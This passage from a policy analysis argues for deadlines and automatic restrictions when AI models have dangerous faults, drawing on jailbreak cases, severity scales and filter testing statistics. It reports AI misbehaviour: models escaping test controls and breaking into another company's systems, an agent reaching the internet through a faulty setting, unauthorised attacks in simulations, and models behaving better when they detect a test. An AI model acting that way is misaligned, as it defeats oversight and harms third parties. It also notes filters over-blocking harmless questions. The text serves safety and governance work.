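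A federal process could eventually replace the state deadlines. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with a federal standard instead, if its reporting requirements are equivalent or stricter.

### What the laws leave out

AI law mostly sets deadlines for reports rather than repairs. The EU requires repairs, and in some cases withdrawal, but a developer has a specific date to meet only if the AI Office orders one.

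Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a deadline for permanent remedies. Some faults take an hour to reverse and others need months of retraining, and a developer rushing to meet a deadline might ship a repair that fails, as GM and Waymo did even without a deadline. US recall law doesn't set a deadline for permanent remedies either, but it does set deadlines for protecting people in the meantime, such as the date by which a carmaker must write to owners. The AI laws set no deadline in hours or days for warning users, restricting a dangerous feature or pausing access. This is the more serious gap, because the developer of a hosted model can do all three within hours.

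Outside evaluators' right to publish may create an indirect deadline. Developers that sign the EU code must give a number of independent evaluators access to their most capable models, and generally can't block them from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days. A developer that learns of a jailbreak this way has about six weeks to fix it before the findings can be published. Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5 in at most 18 days, so six weeks is probably enough for many faults. However, the developer can ask for longer if publication would materially increase the risk, as it probably would with an unrepaired jailbreak.

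### What OpenAI promises

Companies could fill the gap by setting their own deadlines. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the one it publishes for California, and it also summarises how the company follows the EU code.

The framework sets out a sensible sequence for handling incidents. OpenAI looks for them through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff rate the severity and alert the right teams, who investigate the cause, scope and impact and contain the incident if necessary. Longer-term solutions follow once the investigation is complete. OpenAI commits to sending reports "within the required deadlines", but the framework gives no deadline for containing an incident or repairing the model. The framework refers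 to a separate incident response plan, which may contain the details.

The framework lets teams contain an incident while they investigate, so they can respond as fast as in the GPT-4o rollback, but it would also allow a much slower response.

OpenAI has a legal reason to leave specific deadlines out of its framework. From January 2027, New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promised to restrict a dangerous feature within 24 hours could be fined for taking 30 hours, while a competitor that promised only an appropriate response could take a week and argue that it had complied.

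## How should a developer set deadlines for a dangerous model?

A developer should count its deadline from when a credible warning arrives, without waiting for its executives to agree that the model is dangerous. It should have hours to contain the worst dangers and days or weeks to contain milder ones. If it misses the deadline, a restriction it chose in advance should take effect automatically. OpenAI has a rule close to this for models it is still training and testing, but its commitments for public models, and Anthropic's, are much looser.

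A deadline for acting on a dangerous model has four parts: the event that starts it, its length, what the developer must have achieved when it ends, and what happens if it hasn't. A weakness in any one can make the others ineffective. Carmakers have firm deadlines, but these start only once the carmaker determines that a car has a safety defect, so it can postpone them all by delaying that decision. Waymo updated every car within 18 days of deciding to, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

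### What a few days' delay costs

Suppose attackers use a jailbreak for two serious misuses a day, and the permanent fix will be ready on day 30. If the developer does nothing until then, there will be 60 misuses. An interim fix that stops 80% of them cuts the rate to 0.4 a day. The total is then 2 + (29 × 0.4) = 13.6 if the developer releases the interim fix after one day, and 20 + (20 × 0.4) = 28 if it takes ten days.

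More generally, if there are *r* misuses a day, the permanent remedy arrives on day *T*, and an interim fix on day *d* stops a share *e* of them, the expected number is

*r* × [*T* − *e*(*T* − *d*)]

| Interim fix | Arrives after | Misuses by day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 |
| Stops 80% | 10 days | 28 |
| Stops 100% | 10 days | 20 |
| Stops 55% | 1 day | 28.1 |
| Stops 80% | 1 day | 13.6 |

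In this example, even a perfect fix on day ten allows more misuse than an 80% fix on day one. A crude filter that stops just over half of the misuse on day one does about as well as the 80% fix on day ten. So a developer is probably making a mistake if it holds back a mediocre filter while it builds a good one.

The calculation assumes a steady rate of misuse, but a developer will rarely know the rate. If someone posts the jailbreak online on day three, most of the misuse will come after that, and a fix on day one is worth even more. If only one trusted researcher knows about it, the first few days of delay may do no harm.

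For some dangers, a single misuse would be a catastrophe, so the chance of any misuse matters more than the expected number. If that chance is 1% a day, doing nothing for 30 days gives a 26% chance of at least one misuse. The 80% fix reduces the 30-day chance to about 7% if it arrives after one day and 13% if it arrives after ten.

### What should start the clock?

The CPSC's rule for household goods is a better template than the vehicle rule because it counts the deadline from when a company receives information about a defect, rather than from when the company decides that a defect exists. An AI developer could count its deadline from when any employee able to understand the evidence receives a plausible report of a dangerous fault.

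OpenAI used a similarly low threshold in August 2026 for Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the night before the announcement, the company concluded it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in the model. Under this test, missing evidence is a reason to act. If the test had required proof of danger, OpenAI could have kept going until its evaluations were finished.

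But a low threshold doesn't help if staff put the evidence in the wrong category. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI handled this as a security incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company saw a separate episode of model misbehaviour as a research finding, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. The cases do differ, since only the first harmed another company, but treating them differently is still uncomfortably close to GM's decision to classify stalling cars as a customer satisfaction issue. What the model did should trigger the deadline, whichever department hears about it.

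### Can a warning get through?

A deadline that starts when a developer is warned also depends on outsiders being able to send the warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how difficult this is in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, found a universal jailbreak in a model from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. He emailed the company's safety address with screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

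Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no programme for reporting security flaws or exclude jailbreaks from it. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down option that gives no acknowledgement, and a legal form stating that a report may lead to no action. Neither lets a researcher describe how a jailbreak works, only what the model said.

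OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher who reports a prompt to one company and finds that it works on other companies' models may not be free to warn them, and cannot tell the public if the first company takes six months to act.

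Being an established organisation only partly helps a tester get developers to act. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. The developers listen to its findings, but they dispute their severity, decide alone when to update safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act at all. Both authors work with people who find jailbreaks, so they would benefit from a better reporting system, but most of their complaints concern published terms that anyone can check.

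Developers may also have a legal reason to ignore reports, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. The CPSC's approach removes much of this incentive by treating a firm as having received a complaint whether or not anyone answered it. A developer could adopt the same principle by sending a dated receipt for every report.

Anthropic improved how it handles jailbreak reports after the Fable 5 withdrawal. Researchers can now report jailbreaks for cyberattacks without signing a non-disclosure agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. The company also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. In the invented case from the first section, such a team would have saved the four days the researcher's email spent in a queue. Reports of biological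 or chemical jailbreaks still go through the restrictive programme.

Starting the clock with a warning would let anyone start it. Large developers would receive many mistaken reports, and a competitor or prankster might send false ones on purpose. CPSC allows up to ten working days to investigate unclear information, which is far too long for a model that the developer can test at once.

A short check, perhaps one day long, would work better. By the end of it, the developer would either write down its reason for dismissing the report or set the main deadline, counted from the day the report arrived. The check has to be thorough enough to find an intermittent fault. For the invented jailbreak, that means making the 59 tries the engineer should have made, which software can do in minutes.

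### How severe is the danger?

Legal deadlines for recalls vary only slightly with the severity of the defect. A carmaker has five working days to report a defect whether it affects a seat belt or a fuel tank, although it must warn dealers sooner about an immediate threat. Companies don't reliably act faster on severe defects by choice. Eilert and colleagues found that carmakers under investigation took longer to recall when the possible harm was more severe. A developer should therefore write down in advance how much faster it will act when the danger is greater.

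To do that, it needs a way to rate dangers. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in early July 2026, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

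- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist. Expert-level answers score highest. Answers that an expert would have to sort through to find the few that work score lower.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
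- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, can get zero.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the model has revealed an unknown flaw in widely used software, if several jailbreaks are worse in combination, or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

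The third reason for raising the level is the lack of a repair, which makes a problem more urgent on this scale. Companies tend to treat a missing repair as a reason to wait, as GM's staff did.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the score is zero, because every security scanner already detects it. Under the rule against lowering a level, assessors can't overrule the score at the time, but a new assessment can produce a different one because other tools have improved.

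If Anthropic's later tests were right, the scale would have put the bypass of Fable 5 at or near level 0, because other models could do the same. But Anthropic reported those results 18 days after the government's order. On 12 June, the scale would have given the two sides common terms for discussing the bypass but little help in deciding how severe it was.

### How the scales differ

CNAS also proposes four axes, for government officials to use. The two schemes overlap, though each includes something the other leaves out.

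| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
| How many people could get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Whether it works in long tasks | No separate axis | Depth, from a single exchange to work as an agent |

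A jailbreak's depth, meaning how long it keeps working during a task, is worth considering when setting a deadline, because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can carry out an attack as well as describe one. The UK institute extended its jailbreak of Fable 5 to longer tasks within days, so a jailbreak's rating can quickly become out of date.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as similar in style to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a finding one company rates as top severity may barely interest another. A scale shared by the large developers would help with this problem.

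Severity ratings do little without response times. CNAS asks for a "stronger, swifter response" to higher risks but doesn't specify hours or days. Anthropic links only its most severe class to a response, and sets no time limit for it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the new scales with two decades of software vulnerability scoring, during which CVSS was joined by EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide how soon to act. High priority hasn't guaranteed speed in recall regulation either, where some of NHTSA's highest-priority issues waited for months.

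These scales also leave out dangers that involve no attacker. GPT-4o's sycophancy reached hundreds of millions of people but would score zero on all of Anthropic's axes. The recall evidence on widely used products suggests that a developer could rate such faults by multiplying the number of users exposed by the likelihood and severity of harm to each.

### A possible schedule

Each of Anthropic's levels is much higher than the one before, so each deadline should be much shorter. The times below are illustrative. No study supports these exact numbers, but they are consistent with how fast OpenAI changed GPT-4o and Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5.

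| Severity | Interim mitigation must work within | If the developer misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4, critical | 2 hours | Pause the model |
| 3, high | 24 hours | Switch off the affected feature |
| 2, medium | 7 days | Send the affected type of request to a fallback model |
| 1, low | 30 days | Tell an outside reviewer why the fix is late |
| 0, informational | No deadline | Rate it again if the technique spreads or improves |

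The developer would have to rate a jailbreak again whenever the facts changed. A secret technique might be level 2 on Monday and level 3 on Wednesday, after someone posts it online. The 24-hour deadline should then run from the post, even if five days of the original one-week deadline remain.

A harder problem is that the developer scores the severity of its own model's flaw, and a lower score gives it more time to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies like to advertise how well their models resist attack, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They want developers to publish their scoring rules, let independent experts hear appeals, and require senior managers to approve any decision to overrule those experts.

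Appeals take time, however, and in the worst cases the developer has only hours to act. Until someone has tested the jailbreak properly, the developer should use the highest level that the evidence plausibly supports. For Fable 5, this might have meant sending cybersecurity requests to an older model as soon as the first report arrived, then restoring normal service once tests showed that rival models could do the same things. Defenders would have lost a useful tool for some days over what was probably a minor bypass, but in fact they lost the whole model for 19 days.

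### What must the developer achieve by the deadline?

Anthropic's promise for the most severe jailbreaks shows how much the wording of a deadline matters. Anthropic says it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity." This commits it to interim mitigation, so users don't have to wait for a permanent remedy. But Anthropic could begin deploying mitigations immediately and take a week to finish. The promise also has the same weakness as the vehicle rules, since nothing limits how long the company may take to confirm severity. Anthropic's example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, by which time much of the harm has happened.

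A stronger commitment would require the danger to fall by a stated amount by the deadline. A developer that is only required to install a fix can comply with one that doesn't work. To measure the drop, the developer needs tests prepared beforehand.

It is reasonable to hold the developer of a hosted model to a deadline for stopping misuse, even though attackers adapt and an honest effort may fail. If the filter doesn't work, the developer can block a wider range of requests, switch off the feature or pause the model. It may be reluctant to take these steps, but at least one of them will stop the misuse. A developer doesn't have this control over open weights, so the most it can promise is to stop distributing the files and warn people.

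The developer also shouldn't make the deadline depend on finding the cause of the problem. Regulators similarly barred GM and Hyundai from delaying recall meetings until they knew the cause of a defect.

Deadlines for telling people about a problem should be considered separately. OpenAI set its own in September 2026, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, will take longer. The six- and 12-day limits are the firmest that any developer in this comparison has publicly offered. Employees who think OpenAI is wrongly keeping a case quiet can appeal to senior leaders.

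These are still deadlines for publishing, and a company could meet them without fixing the fault. The Frontier Model Forum warns in an issue brief against confusing information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which serve different purposes. Confusing them could be harmful during a live jailbreak, because a detailed report on day six would give attackers the method before the developer had blocked it.

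### What software security does

Software companies have dealt with this conflict for decades. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of flaws, told the affected companies and helped arrange fixes. A researcher who finds a flaw traditionally keeps quiet for a few months, a period known as an embargo, and may then publish. The embargo gives the company time to fix the flaw, and its end works as a deadline because the company can't suppress the finding indefinitely.

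The principle suits AI, but three months is too long. A software company often has to repair several versions of a product and then wait for customers to install the update, while the developer of a hosted model can update it without waiting for customers. If a model were misused twice a day, a three-month embargo with no interim fix would allow about 180 misuses.

Threatening to publish a flaw is also riskier when the target is an AI developer, because variants of a jailbreak may keep working after the fix, while a software patch usually closes the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore suggest that researchers publish only a general account once the embargo ends, and keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret. They also propose an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer at once and publish how long each takes to fix its models. Published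 repair times would put some pressure on slow companies without helping attackers. University researchers have already released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT centre, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

### What should happen if the deadline passes?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the closest existing precedent, a rule for the company's own research systems. Automated monitors watch models during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

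This rule has three strengths. The deadline is measured from the alert, not from when someone decides that the alert is serious. A team that is still unsure has to pause the model, so it gains nothing by investigating slowly. The required action is also simple enough to take without knowing the cause.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent in a training exercise on 20 September exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, the pause came roughly two hours late. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

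Detection was quick and the switch was available, so the delay probably came from the human decision. OpenAI's later document, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), describes a system that automatically stops the work when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also use a central control to stop any research model's output within 35 seconds, and if that control fails, the most advanced models stop producing output. The document treats public release separately, for which OpenAI relies more on classifiers and later investigation.

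Recall law also has a few automatic consequences, which are among its more effective parts. For example, rental companies must take recalled cars out of service without waiting for an official's order. By contrast, GM's penalties came years after the decisions that delayed its recall.

Pausing a public model is more disruptive than pausing an experiment, because hospitals or businesses may rely on it and a false alarm would affect millions of people. Judge's objection to automatic stop sales also applies, because a company that expects a report to shut down its product may discourage reports. Starting the clock at the warning reduces that incentive, since keeping quiet doesn't stop the clock. The automatic measure should also be as narrow as the danger allows, to limit the disruption. Most levels in the schedule above switch off a feature or send requests to a fallback model, and only the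 critical level pauses everything.

Deadlines should still allow some flexibility. A named executive could extend a deadline once, for a fixed time, by sending a written reason to an outside reviewer. This would leave a record of who accepted the risk. Staff who disagree with the extension should be able to appeal, as OpenAI already allows for disclosure.

### Would deadlines lead to hasty fixes?

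A developer in a hurry may release a filter that attackers soon get around. Suppose the 80% fix from the earlier example arrives after one day, but attackers adapt five days later and the filter then stops only 20% of misuses. The total by day 30 is 42.4 misuses, compared with 28 for a sturdier fix released on day ten.

But the developer can release the quick fix and keep working on a better one. With the weak filter released after one day and the better one after ten, the total is 18.4 misuses. Rushing an interim fix does more harm if it delays the permanent remedy, for instance because the same engineers work on both. Even so, if the interim fix keeps blocking 80% of misuse, each day of that delay adds only 0.4 misuses. The permanent remedy would have to be delayed by 36 days before it would have been better to wait until day ten for the interim fix.

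Judging by the GM and Waymo recalls, trusting a first repair too soon is a more serious danger than haste. A deadline could encourage this if meeting it closed the case, so the developer should keep the case open, with someone still looking for new incidents, until it has tested the permanent remedy.

The objection is much stronger against a fixed deadline for the permanent remedy. For that remedy, it makes more sense for the developer to set its own date once it understands the work, and to explain publicly if it changes the date.

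Quick restrictions also tend to be broad, and a developer that has met its deadline has less reason to narrow them. Fable 5's block on biology questions lasted 59 days. Each emergency restriction should therefore have its own review date, perhaps two weeks away, when the developer must either narrow it or explain why it can't yet.

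## How can a developer show that an interim fix works?

A developer can check in an afternoon whether a new filter blocks the reported jailbreak. This is the easiest check, and passing it is weak evidence that the filter will pass the others. The developer also needs to know whether the filter stops variations on the jailbreak and people trying to get around it, whether it protects every copy of the model in use, whether it keeps working, and how many harmless requests it blocks. For the most dangerous subjects, the developer also needs outside testers, who have repeatedly got past safeguards that a developer had already tested.

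### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a developer adds a filter and then tries the reported jailbreak 300 times, and the filter blocks it every time. The jailbreak could still work occasionally. If it worked one time in 100, the chance of 300 blocks in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when the filter blocks every attempt, this limit is three divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts.

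A filter that fails 1% of the time can still let many attacks through. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures across a whole service by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. With 50,000 attempts a day, a 1% failure rate means 500 failures a day.

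The developer should decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results. In the same study, one model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while another failed to refuse in 14.1%. The gap between them depended on whether gibberish counted as a failure. Gibberish shouldn't count in a test of a jailbreak fix, because it is no use to an attacker.

Some failures are too rare to measure by simply repeating a test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will still appear once enough people use a model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe a method that estimates how often such failures occur with less computation. It starts many answers and periodically shifts computation to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end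 in the rare failure. The developer still has to know which failure to look for.

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. If the 300 trials are 30 wordings repeated ten times each, and each wording either always works or never does, the developer has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is nearly 10%. But repetition is necessary because models answer inconsistently. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each prompt ten times, and the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A good test therefore uses many different wordings and runs each several times.

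### Beyond the reported jailbreak

The 99% figure for Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. A filter can be much less effective when the technique changes. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, the strongest filter cut the success rate of attacks like those it had seen by 99.6%, but it cut the success rate of altered versions by only 93.6%. The altered attacks therefore kept about 16 times as large a share of their original success rate.

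A 93.6% cut would still be very good for an emergency fix. But the researchers chose the alterations in advance, while a real attacker can choose them after seeing what the filter blocks.

The filter is also usually one of several safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately and together. Separate tests show which safeguard is weak, and a combined test can reveal problems in how they interact, even when each works properly alone.

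### People who adapt

Attackers learn from their failures, so their odds of success change from one attempt to the next. Before Fable 5's launch, a public contest produced about 100,000 attempts to break its safeguards, according to SC Media. In an estimated 1,000 hours, the contestants found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks and no universal one. As a fixed success rate, that would be one in 50,000. But Amazon's researchers found a bypass within three days of the launch, and the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only hours to find one. Both teams presumably tried things that the contestants had not.

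The time a skilled team needs to beat a filter is often more informative than the share of attempts the filter blocks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK institute broke every system it tested, but the time required rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. A developer could report its own fix in the same way, for example by saying that three specialists who knew how the filter worked needed 12 hours to beat it. A filter that strong would stop many casual attackers, though probably not a government's hackers.

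Different tests of the same safeguards can give very different impressions, as happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack succeeded on none of them.

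The UK institute then tested the system in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. It reported them to OpenAI, which worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. If OpenAI had published only the fall from 10% to zero, readers would have had a much more favourable impression of the system.

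The institute's testers had help that real attackers lack, including live information about what the classifiers had flagged. This makes the test harsher than ordinary use, but some extra help is reasonable because attackers have more time than testers.

A developer that relies on patching jailbreaks quickly also needs to test its patching. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches its model every 24 hours. A tester with a working jailbreak could make many harmful requests before the next patch, whereas a real attacker would need time between requests to act on the answers. So during the test, the developer also patches as soon as the tester has made as many requests as an attacker could use in a day. If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer gives extra weight to the times they do, so that it has enough cases to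 judge the patches.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of several developers' safeguards. The researchers combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They also wrote 360 harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

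To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. They tried attacks that worked at least half the time on 24 more requests, and those that met that threshold again on all 72 in the subject. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
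|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. A second method adds the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and gives less weight to near-duplicates, but it produces the same ranking. In the subjects where random search found universal jailbreaks, the cost under this method is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

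The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit, based on the same rule of three as the 300-trial example. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to about three in every 1,000 such attacks could still work. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate roughly 300,000 of them could still work.

The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. People who checked a sample of answers found that FAR.AI's automatic grader had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% mark. The undercount is unlikely to change the ranking, because the gap between the models is large.

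The main limitation is that FAR.AI used fixed attacks and did not adapt them to the model's answers. This is probably the main reason it found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol while the UK institute found them in every round, although OpenAI had also blocked the institute's jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI ran its tests. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". A bad result is more conclusive, because it means known techniques still work.

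FAR.AI also tested the previous version, Grok 4.3. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the new model had about as many as the old one, or more. If SpaceXAI had tested only biology, it could have reported a complete success.

### Who checked the Fable 5 fix?

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about two weeks after the model returned with its new classifier. This timing makes the leaderboard the best public check of the repaired safeguards, but it doesn't include a result for the technique Amazon found. It also covers only conversations, not the longer tasks a model carries out as an agent.

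CAISI also tested the fix, but the public knows of its favourable verdict only from Anthropic. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, dated four days before Anthropic's announcement, refers to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on leading models. If those reports are right, the public may also have to rely on developers for CAISI's verdicts on later fixes. CAISI could publish the number of attempts, the hours spent and the results by subject without revealing how any jailbreak works.

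Testers can also fail to get the right version of a model. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from verifying the final safeguards, The Decoder reports. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but it used fixed attacks, which can't show whether the institute's more sophisticated attack still worked. Before testing begins, developers should confirm that testers have exactly what users have.

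### What does the fix break?

A filter that blocked every request would pass all the tests described so far. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids this problem with an index that scores models on both the harmful requests they refuse and the harmless ones they answer. A developer can avoid it by also testing a filter on ordinary requests about the same subject as the attacks.

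When attacks are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of everything else. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Tightening the filter to catch the last attack could easily block thousands more harmless requests.

An average can also hide how much more often a fix blocks harmless questions in some subjects than in others. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In a small test by a blogger called seconds0, however, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, all of which Opus 4.8 answered. It blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and all 15 on high-school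 biology. Fifteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, since a true blocking rate of 82% would produce the same result about 5% of the time, but the pattern fits Anthropic's account of its biology block. Developers should report false positives by subject as well as on average.

Better training can't remove every false positive. Companies hire penetration testers to attack the companies' own systems, and a tester's request can look identical to a criminal's, so the classifier needs information about the user that isn't in the text. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to block penetration testing until such work could be limited to people Anthropic had verified.

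A developer that later narrows a filter should retest it with the original attacks as well as the harmless requests. When Anthropic narrowed its biology block, it said only that the new classifier would "generally" still catch dangerous content, so readers can't tell whether the drop in false positives came with some loss of protection.

OpenAI published test results for GPT-5.6 Sol that let readers judge whether its tradeoff between safety and helpfulness was worthwhile. In biology tests, the share of the most severe requests that the model handled safely fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3%, while the share of harmless requests that it answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. These figures cover the model alone, without its separate filters.

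### When the model itself misbehaves

A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy usually involves no attacker, so a random sample of conversations gives a better estimate of how often it occurs. The developer can run the same conversations through the faulty and repaired versions and count the bad answers from each. It needs about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%.

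Software engineers repeat the same tests, called regression tests, after every change to check that old faults haven't returned and new ones haven't appeared. AI developers need them too, because a newer version of a model can behave worse. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

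A staged release can find faults that the prepared conversations miss. If a product has 500 million weekly users and the developer first gives the repaired model to 1% of them, a fault that affects one user in 100,000 will appear about 50 times. The developer has to measure the fault itself, not just user approval, because the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before launch seemed to like it. A staged release also leaves most users with the dangerous version for longer, so it suits a retrained model, whose behaviour is still uncertain, better than a rollback to a familiar one.

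Testing is harder if the model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the tests. The developer will measure a rate of 2%, and running more of the same tests will narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 4%.

OpenAI gives some evidence on how often GPT-5.6 Sol detects that it is being tested. The UK institute found signs of this in 3.2% of runs in one evaluation and 9% in another. In tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, the model mentioned being tested in 16% of cases, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The fall could mean that the newer model detected tests less often, or only that it mentioned them less often. Nobody has shown how much such awareness changed the results.

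Developers can reduce the problem by testing on past conversations with real users and comparing the results with what they observe after release. They should also check the model's reasoning where they can. The UK institute found that automated monitors were much more reliable with access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than with access only to its actions.

### Does the fix reach every copy?

Many customers use a model through another company's cloud service. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it started with its own platforms and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as quickly as possible. This delay was safe because the model stayed off on those services until then. If it had still been running there, attackers could have used an unprotected copy during the delay.

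Some business customers also pin a version of a model, meaning they keep using one release so that their product doesn't change unexpectedly. Retraining the newest version doesn't protect them. A filter in front of every version can protect them immediately, but it may work less well on a product that adds its own instructions, translates requests or connects the model to other software. The developer should ask the largest of these businesses to repeat the tests on their own products.

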